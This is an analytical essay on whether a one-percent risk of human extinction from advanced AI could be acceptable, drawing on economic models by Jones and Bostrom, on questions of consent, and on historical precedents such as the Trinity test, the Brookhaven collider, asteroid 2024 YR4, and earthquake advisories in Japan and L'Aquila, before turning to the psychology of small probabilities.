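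### The economic case for taking the risk

Häggström also asks us to imagine sitting in a taxi with two close relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. But someone with a failing heart may well accept a 1% chance of dying in surgery that could give her many more years. If advanced AI could cure diseases and end poverty, a 1% risk might be worth taking.

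Jones, an economist who also supports heavy spending on AI safety, makes the most careful version of the argument that AI's benefits could outweigh the risk. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in a journal in 2024) starts with a case in which using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones says he made these numbers up. For an average American, a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six times her annual consumption. A 1% risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of her annual consumption. Since she gains 10%, she should use AI for another year.

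Life becomes more valuable relative to money as people get richer, so she shouldn't go on for ever. She should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the cost reaches 10%. If the risk were 2% a year, the cost would be 12% from the start, and she should never begin.

How soon she reaches the stopping point depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number usually written γ. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much. With γ at 1, people in Jones's example would use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they would stop after four and a half years, having become 57% richer and accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

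In a second model, people risk extinction only once, when they adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people live for 100 years on average. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the death rate may also halve, so that people live for 200 years on average. The table gives the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| γ | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings 10% growth and halves the death rate |
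|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones leans towards a γ of 2 or more, as do many economists. If γ is 1, unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing. If γ is 3, it would justify at most a 2.6% risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more.

Longer lives make such a difference because, like surviving a catastrophe, they give people more years of life. Extra money is worth less to people the more they have, but in this model an extra year of life is worth as much at 150 as at 50. In Jones's example, if AI doubles everyone's lifespan and we count every year of life equally, a 50% chance of extinction leaves the expected value unchanged.

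One percent is below every figure in the table, so the case for accepting it is much stronger than a comparison with cancer thresholds suggests. In the models, a one-percent risk is unacceptable only when the future is given great weight and AI does not improve health. In one such case, with γ at 3 and a very low discount rate, the largest acceptable risk is 0.9% even if AI brings unlimited wealth. If AI halves the death rate, the same low discount rate raises the limit above 90%.

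That last result should make us suspicious because it comes partly from population growth. If deaths fall and the birth rate stays the same, the population keeps growing, and a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing will risk almost anything to create more people. Jones also points out that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the chance of everyone dying is worse, and they would set lower limits on risk than his.

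### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom now makes an even bolder argument for going ahead. In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he considers only people who are already alive, and compares building an AI far more capable than any human with "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ageing. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If AI could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live for about 1,400 more years on average. Launching such an AI then increases life expectancy if

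(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The answer is any x below about 97%.

The 1,400 years may be a fantasy, but the case for accepting a 1% risk doesn't depend on them. For someone with 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of immediate death lowers life expectancy by about five months. AI would offset that loss if it added about five months to the average person's life, and better cancer treatment alone might do that.

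Bostrom also calculates how long it would be worth delaying AI to make it safer. Someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year, which is more than the whole 1% risk. So if the risk starts at 1%, launching at once is best under his formula unless safety work can remove about nine-tenths of the risk within a year. For much larger starting risks, he often finds that a delay of months or a few years is best, ideally once the system exists and researchers can test it.

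People may not want an extra 1,360 years as badly as the formula assumes. Few of us would accept a coin toss between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. Bostrom's later models allow for this and for people's preference for benefits that come sooner. Both changes lengthen the best delay, in most cases modestly.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had studied one part of a complicated question and would not defend considering only existing people as the correct moral view. Counting the generations that extinction would prevent changes the answer a great deal, because five extra months for people alive now are a very small benefit compared with a 1% chance of losing all those generations.

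### Who agreed to the operation?

A heart patient chooses to take the risk of surgery, but a few AI companies would be imposing a risk on 8.3 billion people, most of whom haven't been asked. Häggström notes that the reckless taxi driver in his example asked his passengers first.

Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because a single refusal could stop any large project. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, his reply to Bostrom, he asks for more, the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent". He also doubts that ordinary people share the preferences in the formula. He thinks that if most people were offered a lifespan of 1,000 years in return for even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030, they would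 think the offer was crazy.

Defenders of the gamble argue that waiting also harms people who didn't agree to it. An 80-year-old who would gladly take the gamble may die during a delay that younger voters chose. But most people and most legal systems treat exposing someone to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue her from old age. An estimate that the gamble would benefit people on average doesn't give a company the right to take it for them.

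The average also hides large differences between people. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want advanced AI sooner, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long, while people who are young, healthy and comfortable do better with a delay. Jones reaches a similar result for income. Extra consumption is worth more to the poor, so they would accept a larger risk to get it.

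Both arguments assume that the benefits reach the people in question. A poor farmer who never gets the new medicines still bears the same 1% risk as everyone else. The owners of a successful AI company, who decide whether to launch, could become extremely rich. Bostrom mentions that those who build the AI might get more of the profits and glory, but leaves this out of his analysis. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) finds that a risk of a few percent can easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival would accept an even higher risk. Binder also concludes that better safety techniques may not always reduce the risk, because such people could respond by launching sooner.

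### One gamble or many

The number of times we take the gamble also matters. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept up to a 2% chance of extinction from AI, partly because AI might save us from other disasters. He calls this limit his "Faust parameter". Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If each release carried a 2% risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases, and at 1% each, after 69.

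*On extinction risk over time and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that if we accept the risk once because the benefits are attractive, we'll have the same reason to accept it next time, until it eventually kills us, so we should refuse now. One commenter answered that a successful advanced AI wouldn't be just another gamble of the same kind, because it could make the world safe enough that no further gambles are needed. If true, that would justify one gamble, but not a separate 1% risk for every product launch. The models of Jones and Bostrom don't justify that either, since in both of them taking the risk brings the full benefits of AI.

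### Waiting instead of refusing

Society could also delay advanced AI instead of building it at once or refusing it forever. Jones acknowledges that his models leave out this option, and that it may be best to wait until the risk can't fall any further. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, adds pauses and economic growth from sources other than AI to Jones's models, and finds that the growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

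If we care more about humanity's survival than our own lifespans, waiting makes sense for as long as a year of safety work removes more risk than a year of waiting adds. Binder's model has this form. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 1%, safety work cuts it by a tenth every year, and AI would end the other dangers to humanity's survival. The first year of waiting removes 0.1 percentage points of AI risk. If the other dangers have a 0.1% chance per year of destroying humanity, as the Stern Review assumed, waiting gains nothing and we should go ahead now. If that chance is only one in a million per year, as Freitas-Groff estimated, we should wait about 66 years.

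Aaronson's reason for accepting a 2% risk also depends on the unknown yearly chance of extinction from other dangers. If that chance is one in a million, it adds up to less than 0.01% by 2100, and it would be foolish to run a 1% risk to escape it. At the Stern Review's rate, it adds up to about 7%, and running the 1% risk might be sensible.

A long delay has risks that these models don't include. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong: the work could move to less careful countries or to the military, governments could build an oppressive system to enforce the ban, and a temporary pause could become permanent. He thinks a developer with a lead over its rivals could pause more safely by using some of that lead to take extra precautions, since the pause would end when the others caught up. These risks, some of them serious, are reasons to design a delay carefully, but they don't show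 that a company should skip the few months of testing that is often the best choice in Bostrom's own models.

### Do the benefits require the risk?

Jones and Bostrom both compare dangerous AI with a world that gets little or none of AI's benefits. This makes the gamble look better than it is if safer AI could deliver a large share of those benefits. For example, a program could predict how proteins fold or find new drugs without being able to take over the world.

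Jones's second model can show how much this matters. The table's rows differ only in what people would get without the risky AI, which brings 10% growth and 200-year lives in every row. The other assumptions are his. The first row comes from his paper, and the other two put new numbers into his formula.

| Without the risky AI | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
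| 2% growth, 100-year lives | 29% | 26.5% |
| 2% growth, 200-year lives | 4.3% | 1.6% |
| 5% growth, 200-year lives | 1.5% | 0.5% |

If medicine can double lifespans without the risky AI, the largest acceptable risk drops from over a quarter to a few percent. If safer technology can also bring 5% growth, that limit drops to about 1%, and a one-percent risk becomes a close call even before we count consent or future generations.

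Bostrom accepts the point about medicine. If we became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years without superhuman AI, waiting 50 years would be no worse for people than waiting less than ten years is now. He thinks it might then make sense to launch the AI only after those 50 years, when the risk had fallen to a minimum. He considers it unlikely that near-superhuman systems would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But treatments from superhuman AI would face the same delays, unless it can do without the trials. Everyone would already have been exposed to the risk while still waiting for its cures.

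## What have institutions done about small chances of global catastrophe?

The physicists who built the atomic bomb were probably the first people to ask seriously whether an experiment could kill everyone. Laboratories and governments have since faced similar decisions, though mostly about smaller disasters, and the probability of disaster has been a poor predictor of how they responded.

### The first atomic test

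In 1942, at a meeting of about eight physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and if the energy released heated the surrounding air enough, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, another member of the group, recalled in a 1991 interview that he did the calculation and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely" (Horgan, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*).

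Compton's view became public in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would not have gone ahead if there had been more than about three chances in a million that the explosion would vaporise the Earth, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Roughly 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. A one-percent chance of extinction is more than 3,000 times Compton's limit, and he was working during a world war.

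The origin of his figure is unknown. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, notes that the bomb project's report on the question contains no probability and no results from which one could be calculated. The report compares the energy that burning air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose, and finds that the loss was always larger, so the reaction would die out. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment printed by Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, says the margin was narrowest at tens of billions of degrees, where the losses were still about 1.6 times the gains. No weapon the project was considering could heat the air to nearly that temperature.

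In 2000 Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, asked Bethe through a colleague about the three-in-a-million figure. Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large". In reply to a 1975 article that repeated the figure, Bethe had already written that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent doubts that Buck misunderstood, because Compton never corrected a story that made him look as if he had gambled with everyone's life. Bethe's other explanation, that Compton hadn't seen the calculations and was still worried, seems more likely.

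Bethe was right to say "impossible" only if the physics in the calculations was right. The report acknowledged that the reaction might spread in a more complicated way than its model allowed, and recommended further work. Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was sick of the subject by the time he gave the interview and played down how much people had worried in 1945. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the ocean would take 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as seawater contains, plus a bomb of 200 million megatons. These checks justify confidence much better than Compton's number does.

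At the Trinity test, Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, one of the Manhattan Project's senior administrators, was stunned and briefly thought it had.

Later sources give different values for Compton's figure. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of what Buck reported. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which, like Tegmark, uses the term "Compton constant", gives three in 100,000, ten times what she reported.

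### The Brookhaven collider

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei into each other. The physicist Frank Wilczek, commenting in a magazine on the machine's possible dangers, mentioned "strangelets". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible" but still set off a surge of media inquiries. Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to write a safety report, including Wilczek and Wit Busza, who led one of the collider's experiments.

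A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. If one were stable and negatively charged, it could attract positively charged nuclei, absorb them and keep growing. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) describes the possible result as a strangelet with the mass of the Earth and a radius of about 100 metres.

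The four physicists had theoretical reasons to think this wouldn't happen. For it to happen, strange matter would have to be stable, tiny lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the lump would have to be negatively charged. They considered each condition unlikely. They also pointed out that the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic-ray collisions similar to those in the machine, so dangerous strangelets must be rare at best.

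Their rarity depends on what we assume about how collisions make them. The first draft gave three upper bounds on the chance that ten years of experiments would destroy the Earth: two in 10 billion, two in 100,000 and one in 10,000. It described the two weaker bounds as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent later guessed how good physicists came to write this. If the collider were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving them all would be about e^−10,000, which is practically zero. Its survival therefore seems to be strong evidence that the collider is safe. But if the collider had only a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon should have met about one dangerous strangelet in its history, and its chance of surviving would be e^−1, or 37%. The Moon's survival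 is therefore little evidence against a one-in-10,000 risk.

Dar and his co-authors, two of whom worked at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had found a different gap in the Moon argument. A strangelet made by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and probably break up. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out slowly enough to survive. Dar's team used cosmic rays that collide with each other in space as a natural equivalent. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of making a dangerous strangelet to about one in 10^19 per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year, so the risk is below two in a billion per year and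 below two in 100 million over ten years.

They called this bound "safe and stringent" and concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". But at a risk of two in a billion a year, the expected number of dangerous strangelets reaches one after 500 million years, which means a 63% chance that the Earth would have been destroyed by then. The bound shows only that the Earth would probably survive the early part of such a run.

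### Kent's objection

Kent accepted the risk bounds for the sake of argument and asked whether they were reassuring. He multiplied the best known bound, two in 100 million, by the six billion people then alive, which gives 120 expected deaths. An individual could reasonably ignore a two-in-100-million risk of dying, which is about an American's yearly chance of being killed by a shark. But a laboratory would never get permission for an experiment certain to kill exactly 120 members of the public. If society is at all averse to risk, a two-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as that certainty.

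With six billion people alive, a 1.6 in 10 billion chance of extinction amounts to one expected death, so the chance has to be far below that before we can call it negligible. In their second draft, the Brookhaven physicists improved their calculation and lowered each bound on the risk tenfold, but the weakest bound was still one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths.

Kent also compared the bounds with the rules for burying radioactive waste. Britain's radiation protection board wanted operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it was below one in a million a year. The accidents would typically kill fewer than ten people. Six billion is 1.2 billion times five, so if one in a million a year is the most we accept for an accident that kills five people, the equivalent for killing everyone is about 10^−15 a year, or one in a quadrillion. This is the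 same scaling as an F-N curve with a slope of −1. By that standard, the two-in-100-million bound, converted to a yearly risk, is two million times too high, and a one-percent chance of extinction by 2100 is about 140 billion times too high.

He then counted future people as well. If the population stays at ten billion, with each person living 100 years, for the billion years the Earth has left, extinction would prevent 10^17 lives, which lowers the limit to about 10^−22 a year. He admitted that counting future people is controversial, although the waste rules he cited required operators to protect them at least as well as the living.

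The 10^−15 figure is less secure than the argument about 120 deaths. The board's actual ceiling was one in 100,000 a year, and one in a million was the level at which operators could stop trying to reduce the risk further. Its ceiling for killing everyone would therefore be ten times higher than Kent's. A rule for people living near a waste site may also be a poor guide to a risk for the whole world. The argument about 120 deaths doesn't rely on extending that rule. Anyone who rejects the argument has to say either that an experiment may knowingly kill 120 people or that a small chance of killing everyone is better than the certain deaths of as many people as it would kill on average.

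Álvaro De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the subject and co-authored the 500-million-year claim, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He was partly right. A bound gives the largest risk that the evidence fails to rule out, and the true risk may be zero, so we shouldn't expect the resulting 120 deaths, even as an average. Kent stressed this himself, but he argued that if someone offers a bound as sufficient reassurance, we should ask whether we'd go ahead if the true risk were equal to it. American regulators do the same multiplication to work out the most cancers a food additive could cause.

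His paper also goes through several counterarguments that people had put to him:

- **He ignores the benefits.** He thought this only partly fair, because most people would refuse to let RHIC kill 120 people even after considering its benefits. He conceded that physics might one day lead to discoveries that save many lives, which could justify a looser limit than 10^−15. But someone who makes that argument is saying that the risk is worth taking, and the laboratories had told the public that it was negligible.
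- **Such strict limits would stop progress.** He replied that nobody had shown this. More theoretical work and a cautious start to the experiments could almost certainly have lowered the bounds a lot.
- **People value other things besides survival.** Many of us take risks for pleasure, and perhaps humanity may do so as well. He called this "certainly arguable", but thought public policy needs a value that most people share, and saw no agreed alternative to counting lives.
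- **Larger natural risks already exist.** Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which a new extinction risk is acceptable if it's smaller than the risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion a year. He didn't see why an unavoidable danger should justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die of old age.

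The bounds don't clearly pass the asteroid test. The CERN bound of two in a billion a year is slightly above the test's threshold, and the weakest Brookhaven bound is 1,000 times as high as the threshold.

*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, considered whether the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider could make empty space collapse into a more stable state, destroying everything. Cosmic rays have already caused about 10^47 comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, without triggering such a collapse. RHIC was planned to produce 2 × 10^11. That puts the risk below about 2 in 10^36, provided that the reasoning contains no mistake.

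### What Brookhaven did about it

After Kent complained, the four physicists removed the reassuring remarks. Their revised report says that they "do not attempt to decide" what risk is acceptable. It bases the case for safety on theory and says that the cosmic-ray bounds are not central to it. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, noted that they had changed their position considerably. The physicists also accepted that the bounds might fail altogether if strangelets had particularly unfortunate properties.

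The theoretical case may well be good enough. Kent didn't dispute it, and he agreed that the risk is exactly zero if current theory is right. But if the theory were wrong and the risk were then one in 100,000, the weakest revised bound, the expected number of deaths would be below one only if the theory had less than about a one in 60,000 chance of being wrong. He also warned that the theoretical argument and the bounds aren't independent, since an error in the theory could undermine the bounds as well.

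The government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first draft. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought approval again or told the press that the argument had changed, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the original version. By then RHIC had been running for almost three years without harming anyone, which we would expect whether the risk was zero or one in 10,000.

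### Asteroids

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a group of observatories and space agencies that NASA chairs, has agreed to formally notify governments when an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth passes 1%.

The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issued its first warning of a possible asteroid impact in January 2025. A survey telescope system had reported the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December, and its impact probability passed 1% on 27 January, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026). Two days later, IAWN sent its *Potential Asteroid Impact Notification* (2025) to the United Nations' space office and a planning group of space agencies. It gave a 1.3% chance of impact on 22 December 2032, somewhere along a strip from the eastern Pacific through South America and Africa. The UN office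 passed the warning to all member states.

On the same day, the European Space Agency told the public that the asteroid had "an almost 99% chance of safely passing Earth" (ESA, 2025). This was the same estimate, worded to reassure, but the agency's astronomers kept tracking the asteroid closely.

The planning group discussed the asteroid on 5 February. Xataka On's *The probability of an impact from asteroid 2024 YR4 has increased* reports that the group decided to keep watching and meet again in the spring, when it would recommend further steps if the asteroid was more than 50 metres wide and the probability of impact was still above 1%. The *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee* of IAWN, the warning network, records that the network would send another formal notice if the probability rose above 10%.

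The probability of impact peaked at 3.1% and was below 1% by 21 February, according to a UN post that Gondola reproduces. Three days later, IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025) put it at 0.004%. A rise followed by a sharp fall is normal for an asteroid that misses. Astronomers begin with a wide range of possible paths, and as they narrow that range, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, until the Earth falls outside it. For about a year, the asteroid still had a chance of around 4% of hitting the Moon. Slovenske novice's *67-metrski asteroid YR4, ki grozi Zemlji, bi jo lahko za las zgrešil* reports that observations with the James Webb telescope ruled that out in February 2026.

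The asteroid 2024 YR4 was between 40 and 100 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but too small to do global damage, let alone threaten humanity's survival. Even a hit would quite possibly have killed few people, because most of the Earth is ocean or thinly populated land. Yet governments had agreed that a 1% chance of such an impact justified notifying every country.

The probability also meant more than a one-percent estimate for AI does, because astronomers calculated it from measured positions and knew that a few more weeks of observation would probably settle the matter.

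### Earthquakes

The Japan Meteorological Agency acts on smaller probabilities than the asteroid network does. On 8 August 2024, a magnitude-7.1 earthquake struck off Kyushu, in southern Japan, at the edge of the Nankai Trough, a fault zone that has produced some of the country's worst disasters. The agency announced that the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more in the zone within a week had risen from about 0.1% to about 0.5%. It asked people along the coast to check their emergency supplies and escape routes but otherwise carry on as usual. The prime minister cancelled a trip abroad, some beaches closed, and hotels lost bookings. The larger earthquake did not occur, and the advisory ended after a week. In December 2025 the agency issued a similar advisory for the northern coast, where it put the chance within a week at about 1%.

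The agency issues a stronger warning when part of the Nankai fault has already broken in a magnitude-8 earthquake. The chance of another within a week is then somewhat below one in ten, and the authorities ask people who couldn't escape a tsunami in time to leave home for that week.

Italian officials played down the risk of an earthquake in the city of L'Aquila in 2009. Small tremors had shaken the area for months, and a local technician was alarming people by predicting a large earthquake. On 31 March the government's commission on major risks met in the city. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of the civil protection agency, said scientists had told him there was no danger because the tremors were releasing energy. When the interviewer suggested that people could relax with a glass of wine, he agreed. Six days after the meeting,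 a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people.

Seismologists who later modelled the sequence put the chance of a large earthquake in any one week at well under 1%, too low to justify evacuating a city. But many families in the region traditionally slept outdoors after a strong tremor, and some survivors testified that their relatives had stayed indoors that night because of the official reassurance. In 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter. In 2014 an appeal court cleared the scientists and upheld his conviction, but shortened his sentence. He had told the public there was no danger when the probability was only low, and people gave up a precaution that would have meant no more than a cold night outdoors.

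### Why some small probabilities led to action

The size of the risk doesn't explain these reactions. The table shows each probability multiplied by the number of people who might have died. There is no official estimate of deaths for the asteroid, so its figure is based on a hit near a city.

| Case | Probability | Possible deaths | Expected deaths | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic test, 1945 | 3 in a million (Compton's limit) | 2.3 billion | About 7,000 | Went ahead |
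| Brookhaven, weakest first-draft bound | 1 in 10,000 | 6 billion | At most 600,000 | Went ahead |
| Asteroid 2024 YR4 at its peak | 3.1% | 100,000 (assumed) | About 3,100 | Formal warning, more observation |
| Nankai Trough, August 2024 | 0.5% | Up to about 300,000 | At most 1,500 | Public advisory for a week |
| L'Aquila, 2009 | Under 1% | 309 | At most 3 | Reassurance |

The Brookhaven figure is a worst-case estimate, and most physicists would put the true value at or near zero. The two cases with formal warnings still had far less at stake than the worst possible outcome at Brookhaven.

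At both the asteroid network and the Japanese agency, officials had decided beforehand which number would trigger which step. In January 2025, nobody had to argue about whether 1.3% was frightening or take personal responsibility for raising the alarm. *Lessons Learned 2024 YR4* (2025), a NASA paper, credits institutions and working relationships built over decades. Compton also had a number in advance, if Buck quoted him correctly, but it was private, so nobody outside the project could have checked whether he kept to it.

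The first step in the asteroid warning also took only some telescope time and a few meetings, and if the danger had persisted, space agencies would have had years to plan before spending much. Most alarms under a rule like this will be false, since about 99 out of 100 asteroids that only just reach a 1% trigger will miss. Price makes the same point with hospital emergency rooms, which accept a very high rate of false alarms to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack.

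At Los Alamos and Brookhaven, the obvious response to a worrying finding was to delay or cancel the project, and most of the people judging the risk belonged to the project or had been chosen by its director. That doesn't make them dishonest, but it gave them no reason to look hard for flaws in a reassuring argument. An outsider found the mistakes in the Brookhaven draft. Kent recommended agreeing on acceptable limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, doing the safety research well in advance, and involving experts with no stake in the outcome.

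Formal procedures may not be enough when stopping is expensive. The day before *Challenger* launched, engineers at the company that supplied the shuttle's booster rockets warned that the seals could fail in the cold, and their managers formally recommended a delay. Price recounts that NASA officials objected, one saying he was "appalled", and the managers then overruled their engineers. The procedure for raising the alarm had worked, but the people with the authority to act on it gave in.

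A trigger should also be based on something people can measure. Japan bases its advisories on the magnitude of an earthquake that has just happened, without recalculating the odds each time. The 0.5% comes from the record of more than a thousand past earthquakes around the world. Koessler and colleagues propose a similar approach for AI, which is to test what a model can do and tie safeguards to the result. A government could then act on a test result without first settling the probability of extinction. But nobody has a record of past cases that connects a model's test results to the chance of a catastrophe, so someone would have to choose the trigger by judgment.

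## Why can one percent sound small?

Governments have agreed to warn every country about an asteroid with a 1% chance of hitting the Earth, even one that could destroy only a city. Yet some people hear a 1% chance of human extinction as good news. This is puzzling because the best-known theory of how people respond to risk predicts that they will give a 1% danger too much weight.

### What the standard theory predicts

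In *Prospect theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people making a choice give each outcome a "decision weight" rather than weighing it by its probability. This weight is usually too high for unlikely outcomes, which could explain why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

A later paper, Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gives a formula for the weights. For a loss with probability p, the weight is

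w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where δ describes how far a person's weights depart from the real probabilities. If δ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median δ for losses in their experiment was 0.69. For a 1% chance of a loss, the top of the fraction is 0.01^0.69, or 0.0417, and the bottom comes to 1.051, so the weight is about 0.04. In other words, a 1% chance of a loss counts about four times as much as it should.

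| Chance of a loss | Weight in the decision | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0% | 4.0 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 10% | 17% | 1.7 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 90% | 77% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.95 |

If people weighed extinction this way, a 1% estimate would alarm them more than the arithmetic justifies.

The data behind the formula come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between gambles and sure amounts of money on a computer. Their choices implied that the median student considered a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, although the expected loss was $4. A 1% chance of losing $200 was as bad as losing $3 for certain, and its expected loss was $2. So the students overweighted the 1% chance a lot in the first case and only slightly in the second. The researchers paid everyone a flat fee, so nobody actually lost money.

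Tversky and Kahneman claim only that the formula fits reasonably well for probabilities between 5% and 95%, which leaves out 1%. They warn that people react erratically near the ends of the scale, and that very small probabilities can be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The theory therefore allows for a 1% risk sounding small, but it doesn't predict when it will.

Overweighting a risk is different from overestimating it, because someone can know that a risk is 1% and still give it too much weight. Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, found that people also overestimate deaths from rare causes and underestimate deaths from common ones. Overweighting and overestimating both make rare dangers seem larger, which makes it more puzzling that a 1% chance of extinction can sound small.

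### When people picture the outcome

Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is with little regard to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people tend to do this when they feel strongly about the outcome, and he uses the idea mainly to explain why people overreact.

His best evidence comes from Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid it. The median was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. For other people, who faced a possible $20 penalty instead, the median was $1 for a 1% chance and $18 for a 99% chance. A 99-fold increase in probability raised the payment 18-fold for the penalty but by less than half for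 the shock.

*Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* proposes that the weights people give to outcomes depart further from the probabilities when the outcomes arouse strong feelings. If people responded to the risk of extinction as they do to the risk of a shock, a 1% chance would frighten them nearly as much as a 99% chance, and nobody would find 1% reassuring.

In a similar experiment, Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to eliminate arsenic from drinking water if it gave them a cancer risk of either one in a million, which the FDA has called "essentially zero", or one in 100,000. Some students read a plain question, and others read a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain wording, the median payment was $25 for the lower risk and $100 for the higher one. With the gruesome wording, it was $100 for both. The sample was small, and the wording's effect on the students'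 sensitivity to probability was not statistically significant.

Averaged across both wordings, the students would have paid about $104 each to remove the one-in-a-million risk, so they didn't ignore it. At that rate, preventing one case of cancer would be worth $104 million, about ten times the value US agencies place on a statistical life.

Some people may not react to extinction this way because it is hard to picture. Most people can easily imagine an electric shock, but the death of eight billion people isn't like anything they have felt or seen. Sunstein says in *Worst-Case Scenarios* that people are much more likely to protect themselves if someone reminds them of cases in which things went wrong, but nobody can point to an earlier human extinction. People who hear the 1% figure without picturing the event may never have the feelings that make people overreact. This is an inference,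 because none of these experiments tested reactions to extinction.

Neglecting probability can also make people treat a real risk as if it didn't exist. Sunstein notes that people who feel very positive about a product, such as cigarettes or herbal cures in some communities, are unlikely to think about its risks even when the risks aren't low. Someone who finds an AI system useful every day may similarly give little thought to the harm AI could do later, whether the stated risk is 1% or 10%.

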